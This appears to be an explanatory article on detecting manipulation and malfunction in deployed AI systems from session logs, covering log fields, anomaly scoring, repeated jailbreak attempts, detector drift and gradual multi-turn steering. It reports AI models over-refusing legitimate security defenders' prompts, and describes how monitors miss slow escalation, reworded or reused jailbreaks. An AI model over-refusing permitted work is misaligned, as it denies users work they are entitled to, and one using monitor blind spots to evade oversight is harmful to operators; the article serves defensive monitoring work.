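# Anomaly signals in AI sessions: detecting manipulation and malfunction from logs

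## What session logs record and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection on AI session logs means searching the records of a deployed AI system for patterns that suggest someone is manipulating the system or that it is malfunctioning. Most such systems run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text and can call other software, known as tools, to look something up or carry out an action. The operator is the organisation that runs the system for its users, whether it trained the model itself or rents access to one. It logs what users ask, what the model answers and what the tools do. A session is one continuous exchange between a user (or a program) and the system.

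The operator computes signals from these records. A signal is a quantity that tends to be higher in manipulated or faulty sessions than in normal ones, such as the number of times a user repeats a request after a refusal. Every signal has a baseline, the normal range for a given user, application or model version, and an anomaly is a value outside that range. This definition is purely statistical, so it includes harmless behavior, such as a customer writing to a shop's assistant in Latin, and excludes theft by a patient attacker whose questions look like everyone else's.

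Baseline behavior can also vary widely, so one odd answer is weak evidence of manipulation or malfunction. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) cites research in which repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20–30%.

### An invented session

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant with a tool for looking up orders. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, requires it to be friendly and not to give out a delivery address until the customer has entered a verification code. The log of one session might look like this. The last column shows the number of input tokens, the word fragments the model reads before each answer.

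| Event | Time | Record | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11 | User asks when an order will arrive | |
| 2 | 14:02:15 | Assistant gives the date in two friendly sentences | 3,900 |
| 3 | 14:03:02 | User asks which address the parcel is going to | |
| 4 | 14:03:06 | Assistant refuses and asks for the verification code | 4,050 |
| 5 | 14:04:40 | User rephrases: the parcel is a present for her mother, who has just moved, and she wants to be sure the address is the new one | |
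| 6 | 14:04:44 | Assistant calls the order tool, which returns the whole order, address included | 2,300 |
| 7 | 14:04:47 | Assistant gives the address in one curt line | 2,600 |
| 8 | 14:05:30 | User thanks the assistant and leaves | |

The message in event 5 could come from a daughter who wants to send a present to her mother, who has moved, or from a stranger who wants to find out where somebody lives and made up a story after being refused. If it came from the stranger, event 5 is an override attempt, a message meant to make the model drop a refusal, a rule or an operator's instruction.

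The token counts support another explanation. The input normally grows during a conversation because the application sends the model everything said so far with each new message. Here it shrank from 4,050 tokens to 2,300 between events 4 and 6. The application may have cut older text to save money and removed the system prompt with it. In that case the model no longer had the rule about verification codes or the instruction to be friendly, and the user's story may not have affected the outcome. She may also have been a stranger who happened to benefit from a fault.

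A reviewer can't decide between these readings from the eight rows alone. Other sessions might settle the question, because they would show whether the same account asked for other people's addresses that week and whether other customers got curt answers that afternoon.

### The fields of a useful log

Each field in a log helps a reader with a different question.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Account identifier | Does one customer stand behind several sessions? |
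| Session identifier | Which messages belong together? |
| Time | Do requests come at the pace of a person or of a script? |
| Prompt | What did the user ask for, and had the model already refused it? |
| Answer | What did the system give away, and has its style changed? |
| Refusal or filter result | Did the model, or a filter around it, decline? |
| Model version | Did behaviour change because the model changed? |
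| System prompt version | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the system do, and what outside text did it read? |
| Token counts | How long and costly was the exchange, and did text drop out of it? |

Operators who want a common format can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists many fields for each call to a model. A span is the record of one operation, and only the type of operation and the name of the model's provider are always required. The session identifier, which OpenTelemetry calls the conversation id, is required only when the recording software has it available, and developers who manage the chat history in their own code may have to add it themselves. Without it, the eight events above are hard to pick out of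 a larger log as one session.

The convention has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered. A mismatch can be trivial, as when a request for a general model name returns a dated version of the same model. It can also result from fallback routing, in which an operator sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A reader who has only the first field will see the answers get worse and not know why. The convention also includes cached tokens (text that the provider has kept from an earlier call) in the input total. If the shop's software follows it, caching alone cannot explain the drop from 4,050 to 2,300.

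Refusals are harder to find. The convention records why the model stopped generating, for instance because the answer was complete or because it hit the length limit. A refusal written in ordinary sentences is also recorded as a complete answer, so an operator who wants to count refusals usually needs a separate program to read and label the answers. System prompt changes are also hard to track, because the convention has a field for the prompt's text but none for a version number. An operator who changes the prompt every week has to add version labels to know which customers had which version.

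OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI still had "Development" status in May 2026, and every release since version 1.37 had changed them, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Two companies that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore log different fields, which makes it hard to apply one company's thresholds to the other's logs.

### Manipulation, malfunction and innocent causes

Manipulation means that someone steers the system away from what its operator intends. That person may be the user, or a third party who has planted instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Malfunction means that the system fails without such interference.

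*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers fourteen kinds of threat and matches attack methods to the traces an operator should record. Vinay, a security researcher at Microsoft, sorts fifteen ways applications fail into three groups: faults in the model's reasoning, in its input and context, and in the surrounding system. The two catalogues attribute many of the same traces to different causes.

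Zhang and colleagues treat repeated calls to the same tool as a possible attempt to exhaust the service. They recommend that operators count steps, watch for single requests that consume more than 100,000 tokens, and check whether the model keeps returning to the same intended tool call. Vinay describes the same loop as a planning failure. When a task is too long for the model to carry out coherently, it may stall, skip steps or repeat work indefinitely, and because the failure produces no error message, the operator sees only a timeout. The user may also have asked for something that requires many calls, such as a price comparison of forty suppliers, which takes at least forty lookups.

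A change of tone is just as ambiguous. A user may be steering the model a little further with each message, which Zhang and colleagues propose to detect by scoring every turn for safety and looking for a sharp or sustained decline. The model may also have lost context. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Vinay writes that when the early part of a conversation no longer fits, users notice a stark change in personality or goal, again with no error signal. Or the user may have asked for shorter answers, or the operator may have rewritten the system prompt.

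A user who rewords a request after a refusal may be trying to override it, or may be correcting a misunderstanding. Vinay lists a failure in which the model picks one reading of an ambiguous request without asking which one the user meant. If that reading is forbidden, an innocent user gets a refusal and rephrases the request. The log then contains a refusal, a rephrased request and a helpful answer, the same sequence that a successful override attempt would leave.

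The catalogues do not strictly separate manipulation from malfunction. Vinay counts prompt injection among the failures of input, and Zhang and colleagues count model drift and misinformation among the threats. This is reasonable, since many attacks exploit an existing fault. The distinction still matters because an operator may restrict an account in response to manipulation, but will want to repair or roll back the software after a malfunction. Confusing the two can penalize a customer for a software fault or leave an attacker active while engineers look for a bug. How an anomaly spreads is a rough guide to its cause. Faults from an update tend to show up across unrelated accounts soon after the change, while manipulation by users tends to cluster on particular accounts. However, a planted instruction on a popular web page will also reach many unrelated users at once.

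Both works are catalogues, and Zhang and colleagues present theirs as a position paper. They are good guides to where an operator might look, but measurement is needed to determine how often a given trace leads to a real attack.

### One message, one session, many sessions

An operator can look for anomalies at three scopes, and each needs more of the log than the one before.

Checks on a single message need only its text. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing a message with a cleaned-up version of itself to expose invisible characters, or counting tokens per character, since disguised text tends to break into unusually many tokens. Such checks take little compute and can run before the model answers. They would flag nothing in the shop's log, where event 5 is a courteous message about a parcel.

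The log of a whole session shows the order of events, such as a refusal, then a rephrased request, then disclosure. Signals at this scope include the trend of a safety score from turn to turn and the number of tool calls that a single user message triggers. They all depend on a working session identifier, and they reset when the user closes the window and starts a new session.

Some anomalies are visible only when many sessions are compared. If the account in the example asked for the addresses of eleven different orders in one afternoon, the story about the mother becomes less believable. Zhang and colleagues give several signals of this type: a customer whose usage costs far more than the baseline without a matching rise in completed tasks, a document that keeps appearing in the search results of unrelated sessions, and user ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, as if scripted. Comparing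 sessions can also reveal malfunctions. A drop in average answer length across every customer since Tuesday's update is much stronger evidence of a malfunction than one curt answer. But the comparison requires knowing which sessions belong to the same customer and the same version of the software, and it generally happens after the address has been given out.

### From record to flag

Detection runs through a chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them carries forward.

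The operator starts with records, the raw entries of the log, and reduces them to features, which are numbers or categories. One feature for the shop might be the count of different orders whose address an account has asked for in a day. A monitor, which is a program or model that reads sessions and scores how suspicious they are, then turns features into a score. A simple monitor measures distance from the baseline:

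score = (observed value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

If accounts that ask for addresses ask about an average of 1.2 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 0.6, an account that asks about six orders in a day scores (6 − 1.2) / 0.6 = 8. More elaborate monitors use a second language model to read the whole session and rate it. In either case, the operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags sessions that score above it. With a threshold of 4, the monitor flags the account that asked about six orders.

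The result of that calculation depends heavily on the baseline. Most accounts usually have a count of one and a few have far more, so measuring distance in standard deviations exaggerates how unusual those few are. The account might also belong to an office manager who orders presents for the whole staff every December. A monitor that compares her with all customers will flag her every year, even though her orders are normal compared with her own previous Decembers. A flag is a reason to investigate further, often by having a person review the session.

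To describe how well a monitor works one needs cases whose true nature is known. Suppose that a shop has 10,000 sessions, that 100 of them are truly bad, and that its monitor produces these (invented) results:

| | Truly bad | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
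- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 80 of 278, or about 29%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are truly bad, before any monitor looks: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that a monitor flags, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. The monitor in the table flags only 2% of innocent sessions, yet 71% of its flags are wrong because innocent sessions far outnumber bad ones. The share of wrong flags rises as bad sessions become rarer.

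Recall is harder to measure than precision. An operator can estimate precision by having someone check a sample of the flags. To calculate recall, the operator would also need to know about the 20 bad sessions that the monitor missed, and nobody has a list of those in a live system. Recall figures therefore tend to come from tests in which researchers planted or labelled the bad cases beforehand, and they apply to real traffic only as far as the test cases resemble real ones.

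### What the logs leave out

The most awkward gap in session logs is identity. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a model call includes the session, the model and the server address, but not the account or user, so an operator must get that information from another source. Even then, an account does not necessarily identify one person. A family may share an account, a determined abuser may hold thirty, and a business that builds its product on a rented model may send the traffic of thousands of customers through a single access key. Those customers can look like one very busy and erratic user to the company that owns the model.

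Logs can also lack the model's reasoning, because many current models produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer, and providers often withhold some or all of it. Greptime lists reasoning tokens among the additions in version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions. A token count can show that the model worked unusually long on a request, but not the content of its reasoning, which an investigator would want when determining whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed someone else's.

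OpenTelemetry treats prompts, answers and system instructions as sensitive and does not record them by default. Operators can opt in to storing this text with the rest of the log, which the project considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. Arguments and results of tool calls are also not recorded by default.

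These defaults protect customers but remove much of what an investigator needs. The shop's log would contain only times, model names, token counts and the name of the order tool. The investigator couldn't see that the assistant had refused, or that the user had mentioned her mother. The fall in input tokens, the best clue to a malfunction, would still be visible, but there would be almost no evidence of manipulation.

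Logs can also be incomplete or false without any obvious sign. Many operators keep only a sample of records to save storage, and a reader would not notice that a session was missing. Zhang and colleagues also point to deliberate tampering, and recommend that operators compare the events an application sent with those that reached the log.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

European Union law will determine some of the records operators must keep, but only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these can include stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III), and AI built into products such as medical devices (Annex I). A shop's support assistant would not normally qualify.

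*Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article sets no minimum contents for other systems. As aai-institute points out, the choice of data has to follow from the system's purpose and risk assessment. Providers could therefore comply by logging quite different sets of fields, only some of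 which would support the signals described above.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs too, and the law firm Taylor Wessing also gives their minimum as six months. An operator that deletes its logs after six months can still investigate last month's incident, but it cannot compare this December with the previous one or detect a slow drift over a year.

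None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The extra time may be useful, since the privacy association IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

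## Repeated attempts to override a refusal or an instruction

The customer in the shop's log rephrased her question once after a refusal, which is weak evidence of manipulation. The evidence would be stronger if she had sent a fifth version of the story about her mother, or had returned in a new session with a story about her brother.

Operators count repeated attempts because a model's answers vary, so a request that fails once may succeed later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. This matters most for jailbreaks, which are override attempts that seek content the model was trained to refuse.

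Refusals are fairly rare in ordinary use. They made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS, a public collection of chats with many models, and under 1% in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). This makes it practical for an operator to look closely at what follows each one.

### What repetition looks like in a log

The simplest pattern is several filter hits close together. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text, scores each message for how much it resembles an override attempt. The operator counts the messages that score above a threshold within a few minutes or turns. The count depends on what the classifier was trained to detect. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a word list with a moderation classifier on 1.5 million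 user messages, and the classifier caught only 38.6% of the messages that the word list flagged. It tended to miss override attempts, among others, because they often contain nothing toxic. An operator who runs only a toxicity filter may count zero hits while a user tries twenty times to get the shop's assistant to drop its verification rule. When a cluster is innocent, the cause is usually the user's job or hobby, such as analysing malware or writing crime fiction.

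Near-duplicate requests after a refusal are a more specific sign. Automated jailbreak tools keep submitting slightly changed versions of a prompt that the model has rejected, as *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, detects them by splitting each message into overlapping groups of three words and comparing consecutive messages:

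similarity = groups that both messages contain / distinct groups in either message

The message "please tell me where my parcel is going" has six three-word groups. Replacing "parcel" with "package" changes three of them, so the two versions share three of nine distinct groups, a similarity of 0.33. The same change in the middle of a 30-word message gives a similarity of 25/31, or 0.81. Corll's rule requires at least three consecutive pairs above 0.5 and skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens to avoid false alarms on short replies.

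Word overlap would not connect "which address is it going to" with a story about a mother who has moved. To connect them, an operator can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied this method to image classifiers, storing recent queries in a buffer and counting how many lay near each new one. Its threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 0.1% on innocent images in random order, but real requests don't arrive in random order. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera could look like an attack.

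People also reword requests for good reasons. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student told ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why "you" are qualified for a job in a residence hall. ChatGPT replied that a language model has no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the same question, and ChatGPT gave an outline and later a sample answer.

Users can also make new claims of authority or purpose after a refusal. An operator can search for phrases such as "my manager approved this", or have a language model read the user's messages and mark any justification that first appears after the refusal. Attackers make such claims. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed attempts to jailbreak a model on nine tasks and found that an innocent-sounding context was the most common technique among attempts that used only one.

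True claims of authorisation look the same as false ones, and they can make a refusal more likely. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the prompts came from defenders, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group to remove the claims, refusals fell to 13.7%. A user who answered a refusal from these models with an honest explanation therefore risked another refusal, and a monitor would have counted both. Newer models may handle such claims better.

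The same request may also reappear in new sessions. To detect this, an operator needs the account identifier to link an account's sessions, and can then compare their opening messages by exact match or by embedding. Exact copies are common. Of the messages that the word list flagged among the 1.5 million, 37.4% duplicated an earlier flagged message word for word. The list's jailbreak category had 6,403 hits but only 2,199 distinct texts. The raw number of hits is therefore a poor measure of how many different things people tried. When copies come from different accounts, a separate question is whether they share a source.

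Restarts are also normal for software. A program that sends each incoming invoice to a model with the same instructions opens a new session every time, and it may try again if the model refuses one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in WildChat after September 2024 that coincided with a rise in templated conversations of this kind. Removing those conversations shrank the spikes by more than half.

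The most worrying pattern is a refusal followed by compliance, since it suggests that an attempt worked. To detect it, an operator has to label every answer as a refusal or not, and the labeling method can change the result completely. Nguyen and colleagues scored jailbreak attempts with a list of refusal phrases and with a language model as judge. For one type of attempt, the phrase list counted 144 of 150 cases as successes and the judge counted 4. Many of the replies contained no refusal phrase because the model had only restated the request. An operator who relied on the phrase list would have investigated mostly failed attempts.

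A good judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each under different random settings. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, 5–12% changed, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Two model judges agreed on only 89.1% of labels. Labels changed most often for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the models seemed to have no settled tendency to refuse or comply. A user who presses "try again" may therefore get an answer by luck. A change from refusal to compliance is stronger evidence of manipulation if the user sent several different versions of the request in between.

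### Adding up the hits

An operator can score each of these patterns on every turn but then has to combine the scores, and averaging them is a poor choice. Corll shows that if every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after twenty messages, so persistence does not raise the score. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor never flags the conversation.

A counter that decays over time avoids this:

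S_t = λS_(t−1) + s_t

Here s_t is the signal at turn t, for instance 1 for a filter hit and 0 for no hit. S_t is the running total, which starts at zero, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old total survives each turn. With λ = 0.8, the counter has these values just after each hit:

| Hit | Hits on consecutive turns | One hit every ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
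| 2 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 1.12 |

The first user crosses a threshold of 3 at the fifth hit, while the second could continue for a year without crossing it, because each hit decays almost completely before the next one.

The threshold has to be below 1/(1 − λ), the value the counter approaches when every message is a hit. That limit is 5 for λ = 0.8 but only 2 for λ = 0.5, where a threshold of 3 would flag nobody. If the operator uses classifier scores instead of ones and zeros, a long run of middling scores can also cross the threshold. With λ = 0.8, messages that each score 0.65 take the counter towards 3.25, so a novelist with a gruesome plot may end up above 3 without sending any message that looks alarming by itself. The operator also has to choose between a session counter, which returns to zero at every restart, and an account counter,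 which adds up the hits of everyone who shares the account.

Corll's formula takes the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns with a match, plus bonuses for near-duplicates, rising scores and matches in several categories. Four messages that each score 0.5 give a total of 0.95, above his threshold of 0.7. The share counts every turn equally, while the decaying counter gives more weight to recent turns.

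Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 innocent ones, nearly all of the latter from WildChat. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the innocent conversations, mostly role play, creative writing and talk about what AI can do. The false alarm rate is more informative than the detection rate because it comes from real conversations, while Corll had to assemble most of the attacks from a collection of jailbreak phrases. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole class of attacks with identical scores crossed the threshold together. Real attackers are unlikely to be so uniform. The formula also caught none of the attacks in two other collections, whose messages contain no telltale phrases, so detecting slow escalation without refusals requires different signals.

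### Could five hits be a coincidence?

A common argument for acting on repetition is that a filter may be wrong once but is very unlikely to be wrong five times. Suppose that a filter wrongly fires on 1% of innocent messages, and that an innocent user sends 40. If the errors are independent, the number of false hits follows a binomial distribution:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(40−k), for k from 5 to 40

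This is about 0.005%, or one session in 20,000. An operator who sees five hits might conclude that the user almost certainly has bad intentions.

The conclusion fails because the errors are not independent. Suppose instead that one customer in a hundred is a security engineer whose every message triggers the filter, and that the filter never errs on anyone else. It still wrongly fires on 1% of messages overall, but now 1% of innocent sessions contain five or more false hits, 200 times as many as before, and those sessions come from the same people every day. The fifth hit in the engineer's session adds no information, because her subject triggers the filter and she hasn't changed it.

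Refusals cluster in this way among the competition prompts. Campbell and colleagues found the ten prompts closest in meaning to each prompt. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of an answered one. Because the prompts came from many students, the comparison probably understates the clustering within one person's session, where messages tend to be more alike than messages from different teams. The models also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them.

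Average error rates hide this variation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a two-stage filter had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a December 2025 trial on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, independent errors would produce at least five in 40 messages only about twice in a hundred billion sessions, which is implausibly rare. *CT0* (2026) tested a different screening classifier on 210 innocent prompts written to resemble harmful ones. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of them while catching 88.9% of the harmful prompts. A customer whose messages all resembled those 210 would have about a 13% chance of at least five false flags in 40 messages, even if errors were independent.

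What counts as a hit also matters. The first stage of the filter on Claude's traffic sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage for a closer check. If an operator counted those first-stage alerts, about one in fifteen 40-message sessions would contain five or more, again assuming the alerts are independent. The second stage's verdicts are a much safer input for the counter.

An operator can deal with dependence by measuring errors at the level at which it will act. If it plans to restrict accounts, it should sample accounts it knows to be innocent, run the counter over their full history, and measure the share that ever crosses the threshold. Corll's 1.20% is such a figure, measured per conversation. It includes the users whose every message trips the filter, which a per-message rate would not reveal. Counting several hits on one topic as a single piece of evidence also helps, as does comparing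 users with their own past, so that the engineer would stand out only if she started doing something new.

### How Microsoft scores abuse patterns

Microsoft documents how it monitors for abuse of Azure OpenAI, a service through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. Classifiers first sort prompts and answers into categories of harm and rate their severity. A second system then looks for patterns across a customer's usage, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of behaviour that indicates intent and is more likely to receive a high score. Microsoft acts against the customer only after an automated or human review.

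The customer in this system is usually a business with its own users. If the business passes on an identifier for each user, an optional dashboard lists those the system considers potentially abusive. For each one, it shows an abuse score between 0 and 1, the score's recent trend, and the number and share of abusive requests. The share is useful because ten blocked requests out of twelve suggest something different from ten out of five thousand. Microsoft advises businesses to combine the score with other signals before they slow down or suspend anyone. This is sensible because the documentation gives neither a formula nor error rates, and a business can't tell from the score alone whether a user is an attacker or its own security engineer.

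A Microsoft community post recommends a simpler rule, which raises an alert after three or more prompt injection attempts from the same internet address within ten minutes, on the grounds that multiple attempts indicate intent. However, the post's sample query counts attempts per day, which makes false alerts much more likely. If an office of 100 people shares an address and sends 1,000 messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of messages will produce about ten false detections a day. The query would then flag the office nearly every day, even if the errors were independent and no one had attempted an injection.

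### Why detectors age

All of these counts depend on a detector recognising override attempts, but the wording of jailbreaks changes over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat, all dating from February to December 2023.

The jailbreaks' dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak texts and voted on them. The site's archive records votes but not how often each text was used, so the researchers drew ten texts for each day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired each with a harmful request. These 3,000 examples use only 76 different texts, and the repetition probably makes a detector's results look better than they would in live traffic. The other 900 come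 from forums and prompt-sharing sites and needed much relabelling by hand.

A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Even when the miss rate is only 5.5%, an attacker who reuses one unfamiliar text for five attempts will often escape every time, because whatever hid the first attempt also hides the rest. If misses were independent, the detector would miss all five only about once in two million cases. When every attempt escapes, the count of filter hits stays at zero, but near-duplicates and refusals remain visible in the session, which is a good reason to record them separately.

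Jailbreaks can change in wording without becoming more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, and disputes the common view of an escalating arms race. Piet and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, and their main remedy depends on that slow change.

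That remedy is to retrain the detector on its own labels. Each week the current version labels the new prompts, and the researchers train its successor on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period rose from 95.8% for the fixed detector to 99.7%, the same as with perfect human labels every week. The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the first human-labelled batch covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% with human labels.

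Self-training can't be expected to find a jailbreak that looks like nothing the detector has seen, since the detector would label it innocent and learn from its own mistake. For this case *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes active monitoring, which needs no labels and judges a prompt by its effect:

1. A moderation tool picks out prompts that led to a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific harmful request.
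3. The system combines the reusable part with ten other requests that are known to be harmful, and sends these to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

The last two steps distinguish a jailbreak from an ordinary lapse. If the model answered one harmful question by accident, it should refuse most of the others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. It misses many failed attempts by design, so it is poorly suited to counting repeated attempts. Some false alarms occurred because the test model occasionally answered harmful questions without a jailbreak, and others because innocent texts contained words such as "wound".

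Active monitoring outperformed the self-training detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-training detector caught 10% and 14%. Piet and colleagues also ran active monitoring on everything the self-training detector had classified as innocent. This raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In a collection of this size, that means roughly four more jailbreaks caught and twenty more false alarms. The ratio of false alarms to catches would be higher in live traffic, which contains far more innocent prompts per jailbreak. Active monitoring is therefore better suited to showing analysts new kinds of attack, which they can check and add to the detector's training data, than to flagging users automatically.

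## Gradual steering over the course of a conversation

Suppose a stranger asks the shop's assistant which town a parcel is going to, then which part of town, then which street, and finally "and the number?". None of these messages asks for the whole address, and the last one contains nothing a filter could flag, but the four answers together give the full address. A customer checking that she typed her mother's address correctly might ask the same questions.

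Gradual steering may never trigger a refusal, so an operator who only counts refusals and filter hits can miss it. To detect it, the operator has to score the conversation as a whole.

### What averages and maximums lose

The easiest way to score a conversation is to score each message and combine the results. The average and the maximum both ignore the order of the messages, as these invented scores show:

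| Message scores | Average | Maximum | Decaying counter (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.66 |

The rising scores might come from a user who is gradually moving towards a forbidden request, and the falling ones from someone who opened with an alarming question about a medicine and then asked ordinary ones. The decaying counter from the previous section distinguishes the two only slightly. It can't help with the message "and the number?", which scores close to zero anywhere in the conversation because its meaning depends on the earlier messages.

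Averaging across turns made one jailbreak detector less accurate. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads the turns of a conversation as a sequence, then replaced the sequence reader with a plain average. Recall fell from 92.06% to 75.56%, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.82% to 4.62%. The loss of turn order may not explain the whole difference, since averaging also gives every turn equal weight.

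Taking the maximum score across turns does no better. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran four guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on each turn separately and flagged a conversation if any turn was labeled unsafe. This caught between 5.6% and 62.7% of the bad conversations, depending on the guard model and the test set.

Giving a large model the whole transcript does not reliably solve the problem either. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns. Three did better with only the last five turns, and the fourth did equally well with both. Llama Guard 4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with the shorter text. The likely reason is that a long harmless opening dilutes the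 few turns that matter.

### A running state

DeepContext, a detector from the security company Highflame, updates a summary of the conversation with every message:

1. A small language model turns the new message into a list of 1,024 numbers, in which words relevant to known kinds of attack have more weight.
2. A recurrent network, which is a network that feeds its own output back in at the next step, combines this list with its state. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers left over from the previous turns.
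3. A classifier takes the new state together with the list for the current message and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The network keeps the new state for the next message and doesn't need the old text again.

The state changes according to this rule:

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t−1) + z_t c_t

Here h_t is the state after turn t, c_t is a candidate for the new state, and z_t is a set of weights between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.1, the network keeps nine-tenths of the old value. This resembles the decaying counter, except that the network recalculates z_t at each turn from the message and the old state, whereas the operator fixes λ in advance. The classifier also takes the current message as a direct input, so a blatant request can score high on the first turn.

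Albrethsen and colleagues publish the scores for a conversation in which a user moves from a word game to practical instructions on a dangerous subject:

| Message | Event | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User poses a word puzzle about a hobby club | 0.108 |
| 2 | Assistant answers it | 0.004 |
| 3 | User asks for another try and gives hints | 0.012 |
| 4 | Assistant gives a new answer | 0.013 |
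| 5 | User asks for a guide based on that answer | 0.148 |
| 6 | Assistant writes the guide | 0.418 |
| 7 | User asks for practical measurements | 0.860 |

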